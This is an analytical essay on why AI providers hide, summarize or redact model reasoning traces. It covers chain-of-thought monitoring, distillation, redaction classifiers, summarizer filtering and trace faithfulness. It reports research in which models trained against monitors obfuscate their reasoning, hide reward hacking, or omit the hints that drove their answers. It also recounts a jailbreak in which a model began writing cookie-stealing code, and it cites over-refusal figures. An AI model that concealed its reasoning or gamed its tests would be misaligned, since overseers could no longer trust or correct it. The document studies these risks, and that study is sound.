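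OpenAI similarly removes reasoning when a developer changes to another model family, a less capable model or another organization. From GPT-6.2 on, it also does so when someone edits the earlier conversation or the developer-supplied identifier for the end user changes. With OpenAI, removing a whole item doesn't by itself invalidate the reasoning after it, whereas Anthropic's check treats a removed message as a change. OpenAI drops invalid reasoning and continues, while Anthropic by default returns an error if the history was edited. An error interrupts the product, but a developer is more likely to notice it than the silent loss of earlier reasoning. Google's guide from May 2026 says only that its servers manage compatibility when a developer switches models.

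Even if a developer follows every rule, requests can fail when the provider's servers reject blocks they issued. On January 23, 2026, Claude's API began rejecting valid signatures when customers moved conversations between Anthropic's service and those of Amazon and Google. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) advised customers not to mix the services until it had a fix. Anthropic fixed the problem for new requests the same morning, but conversations that already contained a response from the affected hours could still fail if a customer later continued them on a different service.

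## The arguments for hiding the raw trace

Providers need most of this encryption and checking only because they hide the trace. OpenAI gave its reasons for hiding it when it announced o1 in 2024. It had weighed the option of monitoring the model's reasoning, the experience of users, and competitive advantage. (Companies also hide traces to contain hazardous detail, which is a separate argument.)

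These reasons justify different policies. A company worried about clutter can collapse the trace by default and let users open it, but that wouldn't keep the trace from rivals, who could open it too.

### The monitoring argument

OpenAI hoped that a hidden trace would let it "read the mind" of the model, for example to look for signs that the model was manipulating a user. This could work only if the model was free to write its reasoning unaltered, so OpenAI said it could not train the trace to follow company policy or suit users' preferences. It also didn't want users to see an "unaligned" trace, which nobody had trained to meet the standards for answers. Written out, the argument is:

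1. A trace can reveal misbehavior that a model's actions and answers don't.
2. Training a model to write acceptable-looking traces makes them less revealing.
3. A company that shows raw traces to the public will come under pressure to train them to look acceptable.
4. Therefore, a company that wants to monitor its models should hide their raw traces from the public.

OpenAI didn't spell out the claim about public pressure, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

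The least controversial part of the argument is now that traces can reveal misbehavior. In 2024 OpenAI described monitoring as something it might do later. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes reading traces as potentially far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls *monitorability*, or how well a reader of the trace can detect misbehavior or its causes, an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy.

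A trace can be useful for monitoring even if it is incomplete. If a model writes that it plans to fake a test result, a monitor can catch this whatever else is missing. However, a model might leave the incriminating part out, which OpenAI conceded in 2024 by making its hopes for monitoring conditional on a faithful and legible trace.

A model that could shape its trace at will would be a more serious problem. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treats the lack of this ability as reassuring, but the degree of control varies between models. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its trace than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark for measuring it didn't exist yet.

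### What happens when training reaches the trace

In reinforcement learning, a *grader*, often another language model, scores the model. If the grader can read the trace, the model can raise its score by changing what it writes there without changing its behavior. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2025 that a model rewarded for well-behaved traces can omit the incriminating thoughts and still misbehave.

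Google has since measured the effect in one of its own training runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for *reward hacking* accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports, in a passage that Cheng quotes, that open talk of shortcuts in the traces fell by 61% during training, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

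It helps to turn these percentages into counts. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the number rose by the same 26% as the signs of them:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the trace | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On these assumptions, the number of unmentioned shortcuts would quadruple and the total would rise by 25%, but a monitor that counted only the shortcuts the model admitted to would show a 10% drop.

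Google also had an approximate control, a comparable run in which the grader no longer had access to the trace. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty on the trace probably caused the drop. This was a small run that was not part of any production model, and Google analyzed it afterwards rather than designing it as an experiment. It is still direct evidence that penalizing a trace can make it misleading.

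OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning traces had milder results. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (Carroll et al., 2026) reported that graders saw the traces during parts of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.4 mini and every Instant model from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI discovered this with a new automated system that searches training runs for such mistakes. Carroll and colleagues found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

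*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's evidence. It was written by Redwood Research, an AI safety group that saw an early draft of OpenAI's report. OpenAI compared graders that could see the trace with graders that couldn't, and found no easily measurable difference in the scores. Its measure of monitorability also stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, with the same result, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

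OpenAI's result may differ from Google's because the graders were scoring different things. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, which the traces openly discussed, so deleting the discussion reduced the penalty. OpenAI's graders had access to the trace, but it seems to have had little effect on their scores. The affected graders also scored few of the attempts, 1.5% in the case of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

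Redwood Research judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is that training may have caused a rare but important change. Suppose the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only in those. That would be 15 attempts per million across all of training (the review's figure is 150). The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without any visible change in its monitorability score. Redwood put the chance that training had suppressed something of this kind at around 3%.

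Outsiders can't settle the question, because the effect of a weak pressure depends on how much training there was, and OpenAI keeps that figure secret for commercial reasons. OpenAI did deliberately grade traces in experiments, all but one of which involved more affected samples than any of the released models. But these experiments tested other properties, such as how confident the trace sounds, and a habit of mentioning bad goals might disappear sooner.

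### Does this justify hiding the trace?

The evidence supports a rule against training traces to look acceptable, but not yet a rule against showing them. A company could publish every trace and still keep its graders from reading them.

In the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the pressure on the trace came from the company's own training software, without any user complaint, while both companies were hiding raw traces from users. OpenAI's graders read the traces of its reasoning models. At Anthropic, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of the traces of Claude Mythos to the system that assigns rewards. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. Opus 4.6 had also been affected by an earlier, smaller error of the same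 type.

Hiding the raw trace could still help against a different pressure, the pressure to avoid public embarrassment. If a model with a public trace considers a cruel joke about a user, rejects it, and answers politely, the user might post a screenshot of the trace. The company could explain that traces are rough drafts, but it could also train the model not to write such things, which would teach the model to hide those thoughts. With a separate summarizer, the company can correct the summary and leave the trace alone. This seems to be the best reason for showing the public a summary, but it rests on a prediction about how companies would behave, and none of the reported accidents tests that prediction.

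The prediction is also about a mass audience. A few researchers reading raw traces under an agreement would create little of this pressure, so the monitoring argument is no reason to refuse them access. They might also notice if traces were becoming less informative. Calls for outside access have become common.

It is also unclear whether companies leave their hidden traces alone. OpenAI ruled out training policy compliance into the trace, but in the same post it reported success in teaching o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them. On difficult harmful prompts, including attempts to trick the model, o1-preview gave safe responses 93.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI taught the model how to apply the rules but never rewarded a trace for sounding obedient. That is a fine distinction, and a model trained to reason about rules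 has at least learned what an acceptable trace looks like.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model against a monitor that reads only its outputs can still make its traces look safer than they should. One cause is that a model learning to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking traces too. The other is that a model's answer builds on the trace before it, so if innocent-looking traces tend to lead to answers that score well, training strengthens those traces along with the answers.

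A later model can also pick up such habits if the company trains it on an earlier model's outputs. Because of effects like these, Redwood Research warned against focusing too much on keeping graders away from traces. Such effects would weaken monitoring whether or not customers could read the trace.

The argument also matters more for OpenAI than for Anthropic. Monitoring is central to OpenAI's account of its safety work, but Redwood's article on the Claude incidents notes that Anthropic's risk report relies little on it. Anthropic therefore needs other reasons for hiding traces, and the ones it gives are mostly about preventing copying.

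### The distillation argument

The case for hiding traces from competitors is simpler, and its main claims are easier to test:

1. A rival can train a better model on a provider's traces than on its answers alone.
2. Hiding the traces denies the rival that benefit.
3. Preventing this kind of copying is worth what honest customers lose.
4. Therefore, the provider should hide its traces.

In distillation, the model that supplies the text is the *teacher* and the model that learns from it is the *student*. The student sees a question followed by the teacher's text, and training adjusts it until it predicts that text well, one token at a time. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, give the standard formula for the error that training tries to reduce:

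error = −Σ log P(next token | question, teacher's earlier tokens)

P is the probability the student gives to a token in the teacher's text, and the sum runs over all of those tokens. A token adds nothing to the error when P is 1 and a lot when P is close to 0.

In the earlier problem of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, if the teacher's text is only "21", the sum has one or two terms, and the student can reduce the error by memorizing the answer for this pair, which won't help with any other. If the text includes the steps, the student also has to predict that 1071 − 2 × 462 is 147, and that the next step is to divide 462 by 147. Each step follows from the one before, so the student can learn a procedure that works on new numbers. A raw trace also shows habits such as checking a result a second way or giving up on a method that isn't working.

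Rivals can also learn some of this from final answers that show the steps. OpenAI tried to include useful ideas from o1's hidden trace in its answers, but the more of these ideas a provider includes to compensate customers for the missing trace, the more its competitors can learn.

### How much protection hiding provides

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, tested whether a student model can benefit from a teacher model's reasoning when only the teacher's answers and summaries are visible. They used the visible outputs of their teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, to generate artificial traces, which need not match the hidden ones, and trained small open models on them. For comparison, they trained the same students directly on the visible outputs, and on the traces of a much weaker open model that they had used to help generate the artificial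 traces.

| Student | Test | Training text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH500, competition mathematics | GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 16.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH500 | Artificial traces | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | JEEBench, physics, chemistry and mathematics | The weaker model's own traces | 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | JEEBench | Artificial traces | 31.6% |

The JEEBench comparison is the more informative of the two. The weaker model's own traces worked less well, so the students were probably learning something that came from GPT-5.4 mini rather than from the weaker model.

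The 36-point gap on MATH500 looks more dramatic but is harder to interpret, because training on short outputs can make a student model worse. Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.2% before any extra training and 61.0% after training on a teacher's answers alone. Some of Llama's gap may likewise exist because the artificial traces avoided this damage rather than because they added ability.

Nobody outside OpenAI can compare the artificial traces with GPT-5.4 mini's real ones, so Zhang and colleagues ran a second test on DeepSeek-R1, whose traces are public. The artificial traces averaged 81% of the length of the real ones. On a scale of 0 to 100 for shared words, they scored 53 when a summary was available and 49 when it wasn't. An ordinary model that tried to guess the trace scored between 35 and 38. Shared words are a weak measure, because any two solutions to the same problem will share many words, and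 a copier cares about how well the student performs.

If the small difference between 53 and 49 reflects how much a summary helps a copier, then providers that return empty blocks deprive honest readers of a good deal while hindering rivals only slightly. Zhang and colleagues think the difference understates the summary's value to a copier, because a summary also makes the artificial steps more coherent.

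Hiding the trace makes copying harder but not impossible. Training a student directly on the visible outputs gives poor results, and training it on artificial traces instead takes extra work. In some cases, though, students learned more from artificial traces than from real ones, which contain dead ends. The test doesn't show how much a large competitor would gain, because its students were small models and GPT-5.4 mini is far from OpenAI's best model.

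The companies nevertheless regard the threat as real. Zhang and colleagues recount that in February 2026 Anthropic accused several competing laboratories of large-scale campaigns to collect data from its reasoning models and train on it. Anthropic had by then been summarizing traces for nine months, so if the accusation is right, rivals thought Claude's outputs worth collecting on a large scale even with the traces summarized. This supports Anthropic's claim that it has something to protect, but weakens the claim that summaries protect it. Hidden traces have also leaked in other ways. In August 2026, for example, reasoning was recovered from all three companies' models.

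Whether preventing such copying justifies hiding the trace from customers is partly a question of values. Ma and colleagues argue that distillation costs a fraction of what it takes to train the original model, so if anyone can do it freely, companies have less reason to build new models. But cheap distillation also makes good models available to people who couldn't otherwise afford them. DeepSeek released R1 under a license that allows distillation, though that doesn't oblige other companies to do the same. Still, hiding the trace mainly benefits the provider, while the customer pays for every token of a text that only the provider can read, so the argument for hiding it is strongest when the customer gets a good substitute.

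### Rewriting the trace instead

A provider could also show a full-length trace that makes poor training data. Ma and colleagues had a second language model rewrite a teacher's traces so that a student trained on them would do much worse than one trained on the originals, while the teacher's own accuracy would barely fall. The rewritten text also had to remain coherent and keep its meaning, since a copier could easily filter out nonsense.

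The best rewriting method reduced student models' accuracy by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved. Earlier methods protected the traces but made the teacher less accurate or the text unnatural. The rewritten traces harmed the strongest students most, which helps the defender because its most worrying rivals have strong models. The reason may be that stronger students learn the flawed patterns more thoroughly.

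The same approach can plant a *watermark*, an unusual association between two phrases that a model trained on the traces will learn. The provider can later test a suspected copy for the association. In the tests, this identified copies reliably, with almost no false alarms. A watermark could give a company evidence of copying, though it doesn't prevent it.

A rewritten trace gives readers more detail than a summary, but it has a serious drawback. A summary is obviously abridged, whereas a rewritten trace looks like the original even though the provider has altered it to mislead a student model. A developer debugging an error could spend an hour on a step the model never took. The provider would have to label the text clearly to prevent this, and the label would also warn anyone trying to copy the model.

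Copiers might then ignore the trace and train on the answers, which have to stay correct for paying customers. Zhang and colleagues produced useful training text from answers and summaries, and also worked from answers alone. Neither group tested its method against the other's, but rewriting the trace seems unlikely to stop a rival who doesn't need it.

### Refusing requests for the reasoning

Hiding the trace would achieve little if customers could get the model to repeat it in the answer. Anthropic's "reasoning_extraction" refusal covers such requests on six models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Anthropic tells developers to read the reasoning blocks instead.

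A wish to prevent distillation would explain this rule well, because someone copying the model could otherwise collect traces by asking for them. A wish to contain hazardous detail would too. The monitoring argument can't easily explain it, because repeating a trace to one customer doesn't train the model to make its traces look acceptable. Anthropic says only that summaries prevent "misuse".

Many honest requests resemble the forbidden one. A student who asks for each step of a proof wants an explanation written for a reader, not a copy of the model's working notes. "Show me exactly how you worked this out" could mean either. Anthropic says the API "might" refuse, so developers have to find out by trial which phrasings are safe. They can avoid some of the trouble by asking for a justification of the answer, which a model can write without reproducing its trace.

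The reasoning blocks are empty by default on all six models, so the refusal makes the display setting matter more, especially to people who had relied on asking the model for its reasoning.

### The usability argument

OpenAI mentioned user experience in 2024 without explaining what it meant. The usual argument is that most users are better off without raw traces because the traces are long and untidy, sending them delays the answer, and few people read them.

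Traces are long, which is a reason to show a summary first, but a program can do that and still keep the full trace one click away. On the questions that Zhang and colleagues used, DeepSeek-R1's traces averaged about 6,100 tokens, which is roughly 4,600 words, or almost 20 minutes of reading. A typical GPT-5.4 mini summary had 592 tokens, which takes about two minutes to read, and was about a quarter as long as the trace behind it. Someone who only wants to know what the model is doing will prefer the summary.

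An empty reasoning block lets a streamed answer start sooner because the reasoning text doesn't have to be sent first, but the model still has to finish reasoning before it answers. The earlier start is useful to a program that never displays the reasoning. To a person at a screen, the response may seem slower, since there is nothing to read until the answer begins, while reasoning text that arrives during the wait would show that the model is working.

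One argument for hiding raw traces is that few users read them. OpenAI gave no figures on this when it hid its traces, although a company that runs its own chat product could count how often people open the reasoning panel. Even a low count would not settle the question, because the few who read traces may need them, just as the few people who read a program's error log are often the ones fixing the program. When Google replaced the raw traces in AI Studio with summaries, the developers who protested had been using the originals.

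Usability can justify showing short summaries, collapsed panels or even empty blocks by default, but not withholding the raw trace from someone who asks for it, because that person has already accepted the clutter and the wait.

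## Redacted blocks and the filtering of hazardous detail

A reasoning trace may contain material that a provider has good reason to withhold from customers. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a trace can contain harmful material that the final answer leaves out. A provider could train the model to keep such material out of its traces, but this might teach the model to hide the thoughts that monitors look for. The provider could instead leave the trace unchanged and filter what customers see.

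Anthropic openly withholds some reasoning in redacted thinking blocks. Summaries may also leave out *hazardous detail*, meaning information that would help someone do serious harm, but there is much less evidence for this.

### What triggers a redacted block

Anthropic introduced redaction with Claude 3.7 Sonnet because showing users the trace created a new way for harmful material to reach them. According to the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, a *classifier* (a model that sorts text into categories) checks the trace as Claude writes it, and Anthropic encrypts whatever the classifier flags as potentially harmful. Anthropic named child safety, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as topics that could lead to redaction, and aimed to redact only where the potential for harm was high.

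In an example from the system card, a user combines a *jailbreak* (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) with a request for code that steals login cookies from a website's visitors. In the trace, Claude explains the attack, decides that the request is educational, and starts to write the code. Redaction cuts the trace off just before the code, which the user could otherwise read in full.

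The redaction removes the code but leaves the reasoning that led Claude to provide it. Elsewhere in the system card, Anthropic warns that visible reasoning may help people jailbreak the model, and this kind of redaction does little to prevent that. The redaction doesn't change the answer, which begins with the same sentences in both versions. Anthropic abridges the rest, so the example doesn't show whether the answer included the code.

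Anthropic also compared how often harmful material appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces and in its answers. Testers used malicious and ambiguous requests in several languages, with jailbreaks in a single message or spread over a conversation. Material that broke Anthropic's rules was less common in the traces than in the final answers, and turning reasoning on made little difference to the answers. Redaction is still useful when the answer is safe and the trace isn't, but Anthropic doesn't say how common that was.

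Anthropic chose to encrypt the flagged material rather than prevent Claude from writing it, because Claude may need the material to produce a harmless answer. For example, Claude may have to work out how an attacker would exploit a security hole in a website before it can repair the hole, and with encryption the site's owner can get the repair without reading the attack.

Anthropic expected redaction to be rare but gave no rate. The system card reports that reasoning in 9,833 conversations showed deception in 0.37% of them and harmful plans or views in 0.04%, or about four conversations. These figures can't be used as a redaction rate because they came from different classifiers, which looked for signs that the model itself was misbehaving. Reasoning about a dangerous subject can be redacted even when the model is behaving well.

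### What the developer receives and sends back

The API replaces the flagged text with a block labeled "redacted_thinking". The developer can't tell from the label what the topic was or how serious the problem seemed. According to Anthropic's guide as of October 2025, the company may encrypt some or all of a reasoning block, so one response can contain both readable and redacted reasoning. The developer pays for the redacted tokens too.

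In a turn that uses tools, the developer has to return a redacted block like any other reasoning block so that Claude can continue from it. Omitting it causes an error. In *agent*, a note on a fix to the code editor Zed, Fenner links a series of such errors to the way the editor handled redacted blocks. Because redaction is rare, a developer can easily release a program without having seen a redacted block. Anthropic's guide therefore included a test phrase that made the API return one.

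Developers can't read reasoning that has been redacted or omitted. If the display setting left a block empty, they can change the setting to get a summary on the next request, but no display setting makes a redacted block readable. Anthropic treats redaction and omission as separate mechanisms, so even a program that asks for no reasoning text should be ready to receive a redacted block.

Developers can see the label on a redacted block, but users may not. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it promised users a short notice wherever it had withheld part of the trace. In other companies' products, the developer decides what to show. Anthropic suggested that developers tell users it had encrypted some of the reasoning for safety and that this didn't affect the quality of the response. It also said developers could filter redacted blocks out of the display. If a developer does that without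 giving the explanation, users can't tell that part of the trace is missing, which could mislead them more than a blank would.

### Whether newer Claude models still redact

Amazon and Anthropic appear to disagree about which models return redacted blocks. According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet returns them, and Claude 4 models don't. Anthropic's current guide, whose list of models begins with the Claude 4.5 generation, still says the API might return redacted blocks.

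Part of the disagreement comes from two uses of the word "redact". In its comparison of the models, AWS writes that Claude 4 "redacts and encrypts full thinking" and returns it in the signature field. This describes the routine encryption of every trace, including one about the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Anthropic uses "redacted" only for reasoning that its safety systems have flagged, and Claude 4 redacts in that sense rarely, if at all.

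The rest of the disagreement probably comes from the sources' different dates. Amazon's comparison groups Claude 3.7 Sonnet and "Claude 4 models" together and doesn't cover the differences that later appeared between Claude 4 releases. In October 2025, Anthropic also wrote that the two generations differed mainly in "redaction and summarization behavior". By April 2026, Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* mentioned only summarization in the corresponding passage. It also described a redacted block as one with "no readable summary", which fits models that return summaries better than it fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which returned the full text.

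On Amazon's side, Fenner found that Anthropic's test phrase worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not on Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 may not have returned redacted blocks, or Anthropic may not have set up the phrase for that model. The result can't show what would have happened to a trace containing real hazardous detail.

Most plausibly, Amazon described the early Claude 4 models, while Anthropic's current guide covers what its API may do now. Developers should follow Anthropic's guide, even if they never see a redacted block. Handling one takes a few lines of code, and a program that can't may fail partway through a user's task.

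### One request under four displays

Suppose a novelist asks a reasoning model how the security tags on clothes set off a shop's alarm. In its trace, the model explains the tags, mentions a trick that thieves use to defeat them, and concludes that the novelist doesn't need the trick. The answer explains the alarm and leaves out the trick. Anthropic probably wouldn't redact anything this mild, but the trick is treated as redacted in the table for comparison.

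| Display | What the novelist sees | Is the trick visible? | Can the novelist tell that the model's reasoning included something hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | Everything the model wrote | Yes | Yes |
| Redaction | The explanation of the tags, then a notice | No | Yes, if the product shows the notice |
| Summary | A short account of the reasoning | Depends on the summarizer | Depends on the summarizer |
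| Omission | Nothing | No | No |

Suppose a model is explaining how anti-theft tags trigger an alarm, and its reasoning includes a trick thieves use to defeat them. A summarizer could repeat the trick, mention it without describing it ("Considered how thieves defeat the tags, but left this out"), or omit it ("Explain how the tags trigger the alarm"). Mentioning the trick without describing it would serve most readers best, because they would know that the model had held something back. Omitting it is just as safe, but no reader could then tell whether the trick had come up in the reasoning at all.

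This matters little to the novelist but a good deal to someone who reviews a model's behavior. If a model's reasoning often includes dangerous methods when people ask harmless questions, a reviewer can notice the pattern by counting redacted blocks, but not by reading summaries that leave the methods out. However, a malicious user who sees a redaction notice learns that the trace contained something worth hiding, which a summary that skips the subject would not reveal, and may keep trying to get it.

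Developers can still receive an encrypted copy of the trace when it is redacted, summarized or omitted, so these methods keep hazardous detail from users only as long as the encryption works. The recovery of hidden reasoning from all three companies' models in August 2026 showed that it doesn't always work.

### Whether summarizers filter

For the o3 and o4-mini system card, OpenAI tested its summarizer directly, using its standard set of requests for disallowed content, such as hateful material and advice on breaking the law. An automatic grader found that 95% of the summaries complied with OpenAI's policies, so about one in 20 contained something OpenAI doesn't allow.

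On the same test, OpenAI gave o3's answers at least 0.98 in every category, so no more than about 2% of them broke the rules in any category, compared with 5% of the summaries. If the grader was right, someone who asked o3 for disallowed content was more likely to find some in the summary than in the answer. But the grader may have been too strict with the summaries, because a summary often restates what the user wanted, and an automatic grader could mistake a description of a harmful request for harmful content.

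OpenAI doesn't say how many summaries it graded, so the 5% could be quite imprecise. If it graded 100, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. If it graded 1,000, the range would narrow to between about 4% and 6.5%. o3's overall score fell to 0.92 on OpenAI's harder set of requests, but OpenAI gives no summarizer score for that set.

A bigger problem is that OpenAI published no score for the raw traces. Without one, 0.95 is a measure of how safe the summaries were, not of how much the summarizer had removed. Imagine that OpenAI sent 1,000 requests and got 50 unsafe summaries, all of them from unsafe traces:

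| Unsafe raw traces | Unsafe summaries | Share of unsafe traces that became safe summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 90% |
| 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 50 | 50 | 0% |

All three rows give a score of 0.95, but the summarizer filters heavily in the top row and not at all in the bottom row. OpenAI could find out which row is closest to the truth by running the same grader on the raw traces it already has.

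The score is also from 2025, and OpenAI has since changed the system that produces its summaries. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) replaces the standard requests with harder ones, based on difficult conversations with real users, because recent models rarely failed the old set. These newer tests score the model's responses and actions, with no separate score for summaries. OpenAI also runs them without its system-level safeguards, to check that the model is safe on its own. A summarizer that filters would presumably count as one of these safeguards, so its filtering wouldn't affect the results.

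Anthropic initially summarized only long reasoning traces, to shorten them, and displayed short ones in full. A hazardous detail in a short trace would therefore have reached the user unless another safeguard caught it. This suggests that the summarizer was not Anthropic's main protection against such details, at least in May 2025.

All the visible text is now a summary, which Anthropic intends to preserve the key ideas of the reasoning and prevent misuse. These aims don't conflict in most traces, but when a trace works out a dangerous method, that method is a key idea, and Anthropic doesn't explain what the summarizer should do with it. "Misuse" could also mean distillation, which the summarizer wouldn't need to recognize danger to prevent. Anthropic has kept redacted blocks alongside the summaries, which suggests that it doesn't rely on the summarizer alone to remove the worst material.

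Google's description of its thought summaries in 2025 didn't mention filtering, though Google may filter them without saying so.

### How to tell filtering from shortening

A hazardous detail may be missing from a summary because the summarizer filtered it out as dangerous, or just because summaries omit most details on any subject. A typical GPT-5.4 mini summary is about a quarter as long as the trace it summarizes. If a summarizer with no safety training kept a random quarter of the details, it would drop about three out of four hazardous ones, and its summaries would look fairly safe even though it hadn't filtered for hazards.

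Summaries that omit hazardous detail only by chance give poor protection when many people use a model. Suppose ten users ask questions whose traces contain the same hazardous detail, and each summary has a one in four chance of including it. The chance that at least one user sees it is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. With a filter that catches the detail 99% of the time, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%.

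A provider could measure filtering with matched pairs of traces. It would take a trace that contains a hazardous detail and make a copy in which a harmless detail replaces it. After running both through the summarizer many times, it would compare how often each detail survived:

filtering effect = share of summaries that keep the harmless detail − share that keep the hazardous one

Shortening should affect both details equally, so if they appeared in summaries at nearly the same rate, that would mean the summarizer doesn't filter. If the harmless detail appeared in 25% of summaries and the hazardous one in 1%, filtering would account for the difference of 24 percentage points.

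The two details would have to be equally long and important to the answer, because a good summarizer drops asides before main steps. In the novelist's case, the thieves' trick is an aside, so comparing it with the explanation of the alarm would make any summarizer appear to filter hazardous detail. A fairer comparison would be with another aside, such as who invented the tags.

Another copy of the trace could include a detail that sounds dangerous but isn't, such as which cleaning products a parent should lock away. If the summarizer omitted this detail as often as the hazardous one, it would be filtering by topic rather than by danger. The provider could also request longer summaries. If a missing detail reappeared in them, the summarizer had probably cut it for length.

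Only the provider, or outside researchers working with its permission, can run this test properly. OpenAI offers "concise" and "detailed" summaries, but a customer who compares them doesn't know whether the hidden trace contained the detail in the first place, and the model may reason differently on each request. Customers also can't put a trace of their own through the summarizer.

### The cost of filtering too much

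When hazardous traces are rare, even an accurate filter can redact mostly harmless ones. Anthropic doesn't report an error rate for its trace classifier, but it does for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's defenses against malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other material. Those defenses stopped 88% of attacks and raised a false alarm in 0.5% of harmless cases. If a trace filter performed equally well and one trace in 1,000 was hazardous, then out of 100,000 traces it would catch 88 of the 100 hazardous ones and wrongly redact about 500 harmless ones. Roughly 85% of its redactions would be mistakes, although it would redact fewer than 1% of all traces.

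These mistakes would mainly affect people whose ordinary work involves sensitive subjects. A security engineer fixing a login page, for example, could often encounter redacted blocks, and may need to read the step that the filter removed to check whether the model identified the fault correctly.

Another Anthropic safeguard has also produced false positives. With Claude Fable 5, some biology questions caused the system to switch users to a less capable model, and Anthropic later announced changes to reduce the false positives substantially. Those users lost a better answer, while a user whose reasoning trace is wrongly filtered loses only the explanation, which is a smaller loss but harder to notice.

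Companies already measure excessive caution in final answers. OpenAI found that o3 complied with 84% of harmless requests about sensitive subjects, such as translating a sentence that mentions a bomb. On one of Anthropic's internal prompt sets, unnecessary refusals fell from 22.8% of responses with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 12.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's test of the summarizer had no equivalent measure, so a summarizer that replaced every trace with the same uninformative sentence would get a perfect safety score.

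Redaction makes excessive filtering easier to detect than a summary does. If the response to a first-aid question contains a redacted block, the developer can log it and report the mistake to Anthropic. But if a summarizer drops the sentence about a medicine's safe dose, the paragraph still reads smoothly, and the developer has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

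## How faithful summaries are to the hidden reasoning

A summary can differ from the reasoning trace even when nobody filters it for safety. The summarizer may omit a doubt, skip a step or make the reasoning sound more orderly than it was. And if the trace itself is wrong about how the model reached its answer, an accurate summary will repeat the error.

### Two links that can fail separately

*Summary faithfulness* is how accurately a summary represents the trace. *Trace faithfulness* is how accurately the trace represents what produced the answer, and either can fail without the other.

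Suppose a user asks a multiple-choice chemistry question and adds that a professor thinks the answer is C. The model would otherwise have picked B, but it picks C because of this remark.

| Trace | Summary | What is unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| "The professor says C. Go with C." | The model followed the professor's opinion. | Nothing |
| "The professor says C. Go with C." | The model compared the options and chose C. | The summary |
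| A chemical argument for C, with no mention of the professor | The same argument, shortened | The trace |
| A chemical argument for C that admits a doubt, with no mention of the professor | The same argument without the doubt | Both |

If the summarizer leaves out the trace's mention of the professor, the provider can discover the omission by comparing the summary with the trace. That comparison won't reveal a problem if the model never mentioned the professor in its trace, because the two texts will match. A customer can't tell these cases apart, because the summary may read the same in both.

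Omissions in the trace and in the summary compound. If the trace mentions the professor in 60% of the cases where the remark changed the answer, and the summarizer keeps 70% of those mentions, readers learn about the professor in 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of those cases. A perfect summarizer would raise this to 60%, and any further improvement would require a more faithful trace.

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish four things that an overseer might examine: the model's internal computation, the raw trace, the processed version that a provider releases instead, and the explanation in the finished product. They argue that each step away from the computation can lose information. A summarizer might remove hedging, backtracking or self-correction, which readers need to judge how confident the model was.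 It might also add claims that the trace doesn't support. Their experiments covered only internal computation and raw traces, so they did not test their claims about summaries.

### How often traces leave out the cause

Researchers often test trace faithfulness with hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, first without a hint and then with one that points to a particular answer, and select the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. The hint very probably influenced those answers, so a faithful trace should mention it.

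In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models with published weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint. When a hint influenced a model's answer, the trace acknowledged it between 39.7% of the time (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate also varied by type of hint, and was only 53.9% for hints that appealed to a user's opinion. Earlier research found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

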